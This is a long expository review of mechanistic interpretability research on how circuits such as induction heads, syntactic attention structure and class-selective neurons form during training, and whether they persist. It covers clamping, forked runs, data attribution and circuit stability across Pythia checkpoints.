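In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) controlled individual parts of the circuit as it formed, using a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations with the values that a perfect version of that part would produce, while gradient descent trained the rest of the network. Activation patching makes similar replacements, but in a model with fixed weights.

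Singh and colleagues used a network with two attention layers, each with eight heads, and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the network had to give. The labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so the answer could come only from the context. There were five possible labels, but the network soon learned to choose between the two in the sequence, which made it right half the time. Its loss stayed at about 0.69 for a while and then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed. It ended with 99.99 per cent accuracy and could handle characters not in its training data. A full run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the researchers could repeat it with many different clamps.

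In the example sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. Singh and colleagues clamped attention to the previous token by forcing one first-layer head to put all its attention there. They clamped the entire matching process by forcing a second-layer head to attend only to the label 0. They clamped copying by using that head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the logits.

The researchers fixed activations rather than weights because a head can write its information into many parts of the residual stream, and the next layer has to learn where to read it. A network given the first layer of a fully trained network learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights.

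These are the results for a circuit with one second-layer head:

| Fixed throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | The drop takes about three-eighths as long |
| Copying | The first layer's contribution and matching | Short plateau, then a drop that takes about a quarter as long |
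| The first layer's contribution and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first layer's contribution and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: one in the first layer marks each position with its predecessor, one in the second layer does the matching, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. None of these clamping experiments left only the first layer's subcircuit to learn, so the claim that it would develop smoothly alone is an inference.

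A toy model shows how smooth parts can produce a sudden drop. Singh and colleagues used three vectors whose product has to match a target. With single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a target of 1, the loss and the rate at which gradient descent changes $a$ are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

How fast $a$ grows depends on $b$ and $c$. If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because improving one part barely reduces the loss while the other two barely work. The three numbers take about 8 units of time to reach 0.5, during which the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They then go from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 1.4 units, and the loss falls to 0.04. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, $a$ initially grows about 90 times as fast and the loss has no plateau.

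Clamping can therefore show how one part of a circuit would form if the others already worked, whereas a progress measure tracks when that part forms alongside the others in a normal run. Singh and colleagues also tried the usual progress measure, substituting perfect matching into each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measuring how well the network copied. Copying seemed to emerge suddenly in that run because it had little gradient until matching began to work. When matching was perfect from the start of training, copying developed smoothly.

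The three-part account also helps explain changes in timing. Using more kinds of character delayed matching but not copying, and using more labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

The main clamping results held across five random initializations. Still, the researchers judged whether a part was simple by the shape of each curve, and one of their clamps made the task slightly easier by separating information that normally overlaps in the residual stream. They also had to know the finished circuit before they could supply perfect versions of its parts. A perfect version would be much harder to define in a language model, where induction heads have many uses.

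### Why the change is abrupt

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reduced the induction head to a model with three parameters that directly set the strength of the head's steps. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar description from the training process.

Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and then has to give the label for one of the items. They proved that training changes its weights along only 19 of the enormous number of possible directions, provided that all the weights start at zero, each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data has no preferred direction. In their experiments, only three of the 19 became important. When they trained those three alone, the induction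 head formed slightly sooner.

One of the three numbers, $\alpha$, controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, $\beta$, controls how strongly the final item attends to the label that follows its earlier copy. The third, $\gamma$, controls how strongly the retrieved label affects the output. The finished circuit uses them in that order. Under some further assumptions, including that only these three can change, Muşat and colleagues proved that training develops them in the reverse order:

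- **Output ($\gamma$).** An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label. Passing this average on lowers the loss a little, so $\gamma$ grows first, in a time proportional to $N$.
- **Matching ($\beta$).** Even before the first layer has learned anything, a label's average contains a trace of the item before it. The second layer can begin to match on this trace, but the signal is weak, and $\beta$ takes a time proportional to $N^2$.
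- **Attention to the previous item ($\alpha$).** Once the other two are in place, a sharper first layer helps a great deal, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

The loss drops suddenly because the last step helps only once the others exist. The plateau in Singh and colleagues' network fits this account well. During it, the network was already producing labels from the context but couldn't yet select the correct one.

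The theory implies that doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that, on a similar recall task, doubling the pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long.

The drop can happen without anything special in the training data at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found that these samples were spread evenly through training, even though the heads formed suddenly.

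These theories explain small networks that do one task. A language model starts from random weights, has MLP layers and many heads, and learns many other things at the same time. The same feedback between parts probably occurs in a language model, since the circuit has the same structure, but no one has used the theory to derive the timing or size of the bump in a full language model.

### What the finished heads would not have shown

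Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction algorithm from the weights of trained models, and the training experiments have not overturned their account. Those weights are much less informative about why a model has so many induction heads.

In Singh and colleagues' fully trained network, all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. The strongest could do the task alone with about 98 per cent accuracy. The other seven together also reached about 98 per cent without it, because the heads' contributions add up. Removing any one of those seven from the full network made almost no difference. Someone who tested only the finished network might reasonably have concluded that most of the heads were superfluous.

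The researchers then trained the network again from the same random start with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each head. Each head eventually learned the task, but the loss dropped later than it did with all eight active. The extra heads therefore weren't needed for the final performance, but they helped the network reach it sooner. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network, which suggests that a head becomes strong by reducing the loss before the others do. However, the other heads' order of learning speed didn't match their order of strength.

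It is less clear why the slower heads keep developing after the first has nearly solved the task. Singh and colleagues considered whether the slower heads correct the first head's remaining errors. Consistent with this, the strongest head was worst at copying two of the five labels, and two heads that formed later copied those labels almost perfectly. But the other heads did not do especially well on the sequences that the strongest head got wrong, and the researchers left the question open. They did find that this redundancy can arise without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the source of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and it may still have contributed there.

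The first layer developed differently. Early in training, its heads helped lower the loss by writing directly to the output. By the end, cutting that direct route reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the heads mattered almost entirely through what they supplied to the second layer. An analysis of the finished network alone would correctly describe their final role but miss the earlier one.

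The experiments also revealed a circuit that the network can learn but normally doesn't. When Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the rest of the network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" circuit formed smoothly when the head's attention was fixed this way. In ordinary training, they sometimes saw it when there were only two possible labels, but not when there were more. They suspect that partly formed versions work for some pairs of labels and fail for others, so gradient descent does little to strengthen them.

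## What makes a circuit form, and what does its formation cause?

Singh and colleagues could tell what each part of the induction circuit contributed because they controlled the parts during training. More often, researchers have only two curves from an ordinary training run, one for an internal structure and one for a skill, and the two curves rise at about the same step.

As with induction heads and in-context learning, the timing alone doesn't show that the structure produced the skill, because something else may have caused both. The skill may even have led to the structure, if the model already had a weak form of the skill and training built the structure because it improved on that. The structure appearing first is only weak evidence that it produced the skill, because a common cause could affect attention patterns before test scores. Repeating the run from other random initializations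 doesn't rule out a common cause, which would also make the two curves coincide every time.

### Forked runs

A better test is to change the structure during training and see whether the skill changes too. In the cleanest version, a forked run, researchers copy one checkpoint several times and continue training the copies, which differ in a single factor. If $w_t$ is the shared checkpoint and $Y$ is a test score at the end, the effect of the change is

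$$Y(w_t, \text{changed}) - Y(w_t, \text{unchanged})$$

The copies have the same history up to step $t$, so that history can't explain a difference between them. Afterwards they should also train on the same data in the same order, and keep the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. Ideally, another copy receives an equally large change to something other than the target, to check that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size. Forking at several checkpoints shows when the factor matters. The Pythia experiment that repeated the end of a training run with feminine pronouns was a fork like this.

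A fork lets the rest of the network keep learning, unlike ablation in a finished model. If the network still acquires the skill, the structure wasn't needed for learning it.

A fork measures the effect of everything the researchers changed, which may be more than they intended. A penalty on one attention pattern can disturb others, and a model learns more than one thing from extra training text of one kind. So the researchers also have to show that the change affected the skill through the structure they meant to alter. Few published experiments are exact forks. Many, like those with smeared keys and clamping, change something from the first training step, and some then switch the change on or off at different times in different runs.

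### Attention and grammar in BERT

Saphra's argument about BERT draws on experiments in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote. She and her colleagues trained 12-layer BERT models on books and Wikipedia, with 15 per cent of the tokens hidden.

Chen and colleagues use the term "syntactic attention structure" for the heads' links between grammatically related words. To measure it, they took newspaper text with known grammatical relations and picked the head that was best at finding each relation. The score is the share of words for which that head's strongest link leads to the right partner. They measured grammatical ability separately, with 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence.

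To date a sudden change in a curve $f$, they looked for the step at which it accelerates most:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The jump in attention structure that Saphra described came at the start of this drop, and the jump in grammar scores came while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues ruled out two uninteresting explanations for the jumps: that the test counted answers only as right or wrong, and that the weights were moving further at each step. The jumps remained when they used continuous scores and when they plotted the curves against the distance the weights had travelled.

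This is still only evidence about timing. To intervene, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{fill-in}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention, and a negative one rewards it. These are the averages over three runs for each setting, with the added term left out of the loss:

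| Attention between linked words | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

The penalty lowered grammar scores, and it doesn't seem to have done so just by making the models worse at everything. By step 300,000, the penalised models had almost exactly the loss that ordinary models had at step 100,000, but they scored 0.62 on grammar where the ordinary models had scored 0.74. The rewarded models had the highest loss of all but normal grammar scores. With three runs and standard errors of up to 0.05 at step 300,000, the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but grammar scores clearly don't depend on loss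 alone.

Chen and colleagues say that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong as a general claim. The penalised models scored above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so they had learned some grammar without the structure. Chen and colleagues also accept that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

The rewarded models also show that an interpretable structure doesn't necessarily make a model better. They improved faster at first, but by step 100,000 they assigned the hidden word only about half as much probability as ordinary models did. This is presumably because more attention between linked words left less for everything else.

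### When the penalty ends

The penalised models' loss also dropped suddenly, but at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. Chen and colleagues think these models were learning to use distant context instead of grammar. The models' predictions improved first when they could see a long stretch of surrounding text, and only later with a short one.

This suggested that the two strategies compete, so the researchers tried penalising the structure for a while and then stopping. Penalising it for 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. Longer penalties delayed and weakened it, and after the longest ones the usual jump never happened. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended during the early drop, at around step 6,000, even when all models had 50,000 further steps to recover.

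The brief penalty also produced slightly better models at step 100,000, with a loss of 1.75 against 1.77, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. So the early penalty sped up training a little, but there is no sign that it improved the final model.

### Did the penalty hit more than grammar?

Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also partly penalises attention to nearby words. The results show signs of this, since the nearest words receive most of the attention in an ordinary BERT but did not in the penalised models. The penalty may therefore have hurt the models' grammar by making local context harder to use, and the specialised heads may not have mattered in themselves.

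Chen and colleagues' main reply to the general problem is that grammar scores always rose sharply after the structure had formed, even when they changed the time it formed. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a common cause, because an intervention that delays access to local context would delay both the structure and the rise in scores. They concede that something closely associated with the structure may matter instead. A good control would be to penalise attention between unrelated words that are as far apart as the related ones. If this lowered grammar scores much less, the case for the specialised heads would be considerably stronger.

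### Neurons that respond to one class

In image classifiers, many neurons respond mostly to a single class of object, such as one breed of dog. Outside the last layers, removing them from a finished network does surprisingly little harm, but other neurons may be covering for them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to develop such neurons at all. They scored each neuron by

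$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, one that responds three times as strongly to its favourite class scores 0.5, and one that responds to nothing else scores 1. They then added the average score to the loss, so that training would push it down or up.

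In ResNet18, an image network trained on small photographs, reducing the average selectivity score from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent, averaged over 20 random starts. Accuracy returned to its original level when the score reached 0.12, and declined as the score fell further. In a second network, ResNet20, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 made no difference to accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks, and strongly encouraging it cut ResNet18's accuracy to about 25 per cent. So these networks normally develop more selectivity than they need, though the excess reduced accuracy only in ResNet18.

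A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep the same class information by spreading it over groups of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of neurons most selective for a class. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore worked as intended in most of the network. This check is better than those in most intervention studies, and it was possible because Leavitt and Morcos could specify exactly how the network might get around the penalty.

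It is odd that networks develop so many class-selective neurons if they do as well or better with fewer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked these neurons through the training of ResNet-50, a larger network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs and stayed fairly low for the rest of the 90 epochs. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers also did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the effect was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are left over from early training.

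They then tested whether the early peak is useful by penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times:

- **From the start of training.** Accuracy was clearly lower, and the network had not recovered after 60 epochs.
- **From the end of the first epoch, or any of the next four.** Accuracy was close to normal, even with the same strong penalty.
- **For the first four epochs only.** Accuracy suffered at first but had caught up by epoch 20.

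The networks in the first two results both had to work with low selectivity from the second epoch on, so the lasting difference between them must come from the first epoch. Someone who had only applied the penalty throughout training would have concluded that the finished network needs selective neurons.

But the third result makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that early selectivity is critical to successful training. These networks also missed the peak, yet they recovered once the penalty ended. It seems more accurate to say that a network struggles if it starts training under a strong penalty that is never removed. The penalty also made networks predict a few classes far too often in the first epochs, the opposite of what one might expect from less selective neurons. A penalty a twentieth as strong made no noticeable difference, regardless of when it began.

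In the ablations of early and middle layers, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones, from the first epochs onward. The selective neurons did become less important over time. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that they serve as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost linearly, when later layers can simply pass on what the early ones have detected. They support this by showing that early and late layers represent images similarly at that stage, but they call the explanation speculation and leave the mechanism open.

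### Data that favours in-context learning

Researchers can use a penalty to suppress a structure and see what happens without it, but this tells them little about why ordinary training produces the structure. They have to change the training data to learn that.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels whose statistics they could control. In-context learning emerged when the data was bursty, meaning that items came in clusters, as when a character's name fills one chapter of a novel and is absent from the next. A large number of rare classes also helped, as did labels whose meaning changed from one sequence to another. All of these make context more useful than memory. A network has few opportunities to memorise a rare item, but if the item has just appeared, its label is already in the context.

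Data that favoured one way of learning tended to weaken the other. Both could exist in the same model when the data had a few very common classes and many rare ones. Word frequencies in natural language are skewed like this. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention layers, did not acquire in-context learning from the same data, so it depends on the architecture as well as the data.

### Circuits for recalling facts

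A language model has to store facts about particular people in its weights unless the context contains them. In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues trained language models on invented biographies to study how this happens. The models first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Their performance then stayed flat for a while before they learned which fact belonged to which person.

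During the plateau, the models were forming attention circuits that carry information about the person's name to the place where the model needs the fact. Until those circuits exist, storing facts about individuals is of little use. The researchers tested this by training new models with attention patterns taken from different points in an earlier run. Patterns from after the plateau helped the new models learn the facts sooner. This experiment resembles clamping and is better evidence than the timing alone.

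The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others in the training data. The model can presumably form the circuit on the few people who appear often and then use it for everyone else. Changing how often examples appear can therefore make a circuit form sooner, even if the data contains no new information.

### Hierarchy in the data

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, make the more ambitious proposal that one property of data explains induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect. Function vectors are activations that carry information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. The Hydra effect is the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate when researchers remove an earlier part, as the backup name movers do.

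They hypothesize that all three come from hierarchy in the data, in which one hidden choice, such as an article's topic, shapes a whole text and further choices shape its parts. To test this, they generated sequences of segments. Each segment had its own hidden state, each sequence had a global one, and one token per segment depended on both. A model could therefore predict that token better by combining clues from several segments. The control data had the same segments and overall token frequencies but no global state, so earlier segments did not help predict that token.

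When identical transformers were trained on the two kinds of data, induction heads, function vectors and compensation between heads all appeared with hierarchical data and were close to zero without it. The differences were very large, ranging from 1.82 to 4.46 standard deviations. The exception was compensation between whole layers, where the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

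Rohweder and colleagues then trained larger models on two artificial languages. In one, each word depended only on the few words before it, and the model developed none of the three phenomena. In the other, which had nested grammatical rules, induction heads formed abruptly at around step 6,000, and their later development looked much like that of the heads in OLMo-1B, a model trained on real text.

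These experiments show convincingly that the training data matters, but it is less clear that hierarchy is the reason. In the control data for the small models, earlier segments were useless by design, so a mechanism that looks back across segments could not have helped those models. The larger comparison is also hard to interpret because each document in the language with grammatical rules had its own set of common words, which kept recurring. This is very close to the burstiness that Chan and colleagues had already linked to in-context learning.

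The paper calls hierarchy an absolute necessity for the three phenomena. But Nanda and colleagues' two-layer transformer formed induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no hierarchy unless any repetition counts as hierarchy. A fairer comparison would use non-hierarchical data in which earlier text is just as useful for prediction as it is in hierarchical data.

### From a head back to its training examples

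Artificial data gives researchers control, but it can't show which parts of a real training set build a circuit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates this for single attention heads in Pythia. For each training example $z$, it computes

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where all the gradients concern only the weights of that head. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the example pulls on those weights. The function $f$ measures how well the head does its job, which for an induction head means how much it raises the logit of the right token in repeated random sequences. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights move, and the researchers approximate it because it is far too large to compute exactly. The score is positive if more weight on the example should make the head stronger.

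The highest-scoring examples were very repetitive. Many came from XML, LaTeX and program code, and some were meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters. This makes sense for a head that continues repeated patterns, though few people would choose such text to improve a model.

Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by retraining. In the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, they ranked about a million examples from the thousand steps in which the head forms and selected the top 100,000. They trained the model again with those examples added a second time or with their gradients removed. Some runs started from a published checkpoint and others from scratch, but all used Pythia's original random seeds and data order. As the right kind of control, the researchers also trained other copies with the same number of random examples added or removed.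 This experiment comes close to the ideal forked run.

Removing the selected examples delayed the head's formation, and repeating them made it form sooner. The random changes had almost no effect. The same held for models with up to 160 million weights and for previous-token heads. A stricter control for the smallest model added text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected examples, and similar in other respects. This text sped up formation less than the selected examples did, so the method finds more than simple repetition.

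The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the training window by between 10 and 16 per cent:

| Model size | Normal data | With synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
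| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

All of this text came from patterns found with the smallest model. Patterns found with the 160-million-weight model raised its score only to 0.521, so it may be possible to choose data for a large model by studying a small one. But none of the retrained models had more than 160 million weights.

No particular examples seem to be essential for induction heads to form. The heads ended up about equally strong with or without the selected text, and the score still rose when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples during the period of formation. The data mainly affects how fast the heads form. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the attribution question. One is what an example contributed to a specific model, given the order of its training data, and the other is what the example would contribute if one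 shuffled the data and trained again. The answers can differ because later data tends to have more influence. For induction heads the order seems to matter little, since highly ranked examples from different stages of training worked about equally well when the researchers swapped them in.

Results for a single head can still be misleading. In the model with 160 million weights, the same intervention strengthened some heads and weakened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who tracked only that head might think that the extra data had prevented the circuit from forming, when other heads were performing induction instead.

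The paper treats its interventions as direct causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. Adding repetitive text made the heads form sooner and in-context learning improve sooner, and removing it delayed both. But the change in data may have affected the heads and in-context learning separately. Training on more repetitive text favors every mechanism that uses earlier context, not only induction heads. The paper acknowledges that such hidden factors are possible. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the repetitive text and preventing induction heads from forming in one of them. If in-context learning improved equally in both, the heads would not be the reason for the improvement.

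## Do circuits persist, and do they recur across models?

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have analysed it, so it matters whether a circuit found at one checkpoint is still there later. The answer depends on whether one compares the model's behaviour, its algorithm or its components, because any of these can change while another stays the same. The behaviour is the model's output, such as "Mary" as the recipient of John's gift. The algorithm is the series of steps that produces this output, such as detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. The components are the particular heads and MLP layers that carry out those steps.

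### New heads for the same steps

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at all 154 checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks that small models can learn. One was the John and Mary task, and in the others the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and choose "he" to refer back to Paul. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80 per cent.

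Behaviour was the most stable. All the models except the smallest ended up performing about equally well, and they rarely lost a skill. They also learned each task after a similar amount of text. Extra size eventually stopped helping, and on the John and Mary task the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. The relevant heads appeared on a similar schedule in models of different sizes, with induction heads forming soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion.

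Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role towards the end of training, just as another head took it on. The model's performance stayed steady through both changes.

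To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the John and Mary circuit in the finished Pythia-160M. They then used path patching to measure how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads that the algorithm uses for this step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect this step}}$$

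For the S-inhibition heads, for example, the denominator is the effect of ablating all the heads that come before the name movers. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even when heads changed roles. The same was true of the larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights.

The algorithm was not identical in every model. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the right name, whereas the corresponding heads in Pythia lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task.

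These results partly answer the complaint that circuit studies describe only one snapshot. A description of the steps in the finished Pythia-160M would have been correct for nearly all of its training, and a good first guess about much larger models. A description that also named the heads would have gone out of date. For example, head 6 was a name mover at 20 billion tokens but stopped being one soon afterwards.

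The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from only one of the four tasks, though. A share of 50 per cent also leaves plenty of room for other mechanisms, which could change without affecting the measure much. The researchers selected heads at each checkpoint by how well they fitted roles in the known algorithm, so their test was better at showing that this algorithm persisted than at finding a new one beside it. Tigges and colleagues accept that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All their models came from one family, with the same architecture and training data.

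The full circuits varied more than the algorithm did. Larger models had more stable sets of components, but the pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

### Self-repair and changes of role

Performance may hold steady partly because of self-repair, the kind of compensation that the backup name movers provide in GPT-2 small. Those backups take over immediately, with no change in their weights, whereas replacing a head during training is slower and does change the weights. The two could be connected. If backups already compensate for a name mover, the loss hardly rises when that head gradually stops performing its role, so gradient descent does little to restore it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair contributes but did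 not test this. One test would be to ablate head 6 shortly before it changed and see whether the heads that later took over did so immediately.

A head may also lose its characteristic attention pattern and still matter to the circuit. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. To compare the first set of heads that met this standard, $A$, with the final set, $B$, Xu used the Jaccard index:

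$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between the early and final sets of heads, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was between 0.29 and 0.33 in all three models. These figures are coarse because the final sets contained only three or four heads. In OLMo-1B, no head dropped out, and the overlap was low only because others joined late. In OLMoE, however, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 and 1.

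Ablation showed that such heads can either stop contributing to the task or contribute in a different way. Removing the three that dropped out in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 10.2 percentage points early in training but made no real difference at the end, when they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token. Removing the OLMoE head whose score had fallen to 1 still lowered the finished model's accuracy by 3.1 points, which was only about 4 to 5 per cent to begin with. That head now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is another step in continuing a pattern, so a search for only the standard induction pattern would have missed its role. Xu had one training run per model, so other runs might give different results.

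### In-context learning that fades

In other cases the algorithm itself changes. Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that bursty data leads transformers to learn from context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained similar models for up to a hundred times as long and found that this ability often disappears.

Their transformers were given eight labelled handwritten characters and then had to label another. Each kind of character had the same label throughout training, so a model could either find the label in the context or use one memorized in training. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the models on sequences with the characters randomly relabelled as 0 or 1, where memorized labels were no help. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined while the training loss kept falling, so the loss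 alone would not have revealed the decline.

Adding layers did not prevent the decline of in-context learning. The decline was slower when the training data contained more kinds of character, and it came later when some kinds were moderately more common than others. Natural language has both properties, which Singh and colleagues thought might explain why nobody had documented the effect in large language models. Penalizing large weights was the most reliable remedy, and it preserved in-context learning for as long as they trained. They describe the effect as roughly the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to one that relies on memory.

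Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out what changes inside a two-layer network like the one in their clamping experiments. Each sequence again had two labelled characters and a third to label. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, using its memory to choose between the labels in the context and then copying the chosen one. When the right label was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance.

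One test swapped the labels of the two characters in the context. Early in training the network mostly gave the swapped label, which means it was following the context. By the end it gave the label it had learned in training.

The second-layer heads copied labels both before and after this change, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, to attending to their own position. The researchers replaced the second layer at every checkpoint with the one from the end of training, which had little effect on behaviour once the circuit had initially formed. When they fixed the first layer at an earlier checkpoint, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. This is the reverse of the Pythia result, because the copying heads persisted while the algorithm they were part of changed.

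It may seem odd that the network learns a strategy that it later abandons. Singh and colleagues explain this with an extension of the toy model from their clamping experiments. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\, a^2 d^2$$

Here $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies share, while $a$ and $d$ stand for the two possible roles of the first layer. The last term penalizes having both roles. The loss is $\mu$ if the network learns from context ($abc = 1$ and $d = 0$) and zero if it uses the hybrid strategy ($dbc = 1$ and $a = 0$). In the full version, $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20 each, so $d$ takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore appears first, and the hybrid strategy later replaces it.

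The toy model implies that in-context learning should last if it is as good as the alternative ($\mu = 0$). The researchers suspected that it was slightly worse because the network had to match two different drawings of the same character. When they used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with MLPs. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the toy model suggested the experiment.

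The shared second layer also helps in-context learning develop. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the hybrid strategy.

It is unclear how general the fading is. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes it in another artificial task, but *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found no fading in one setting and only partial fading in another, even after millions of steps. The 2024 paper concludes that we should expect fading when learning from context ends up worse than using memory, which fits the role of $\mu$.

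### From induction to function vectors

Induction heads in language models can also come to perform a different function. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which encode a prompt's task. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer illustrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

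In a study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads had no members in common in seven of the models. However, heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 per cent of heads. This complicates ablation, because removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads.

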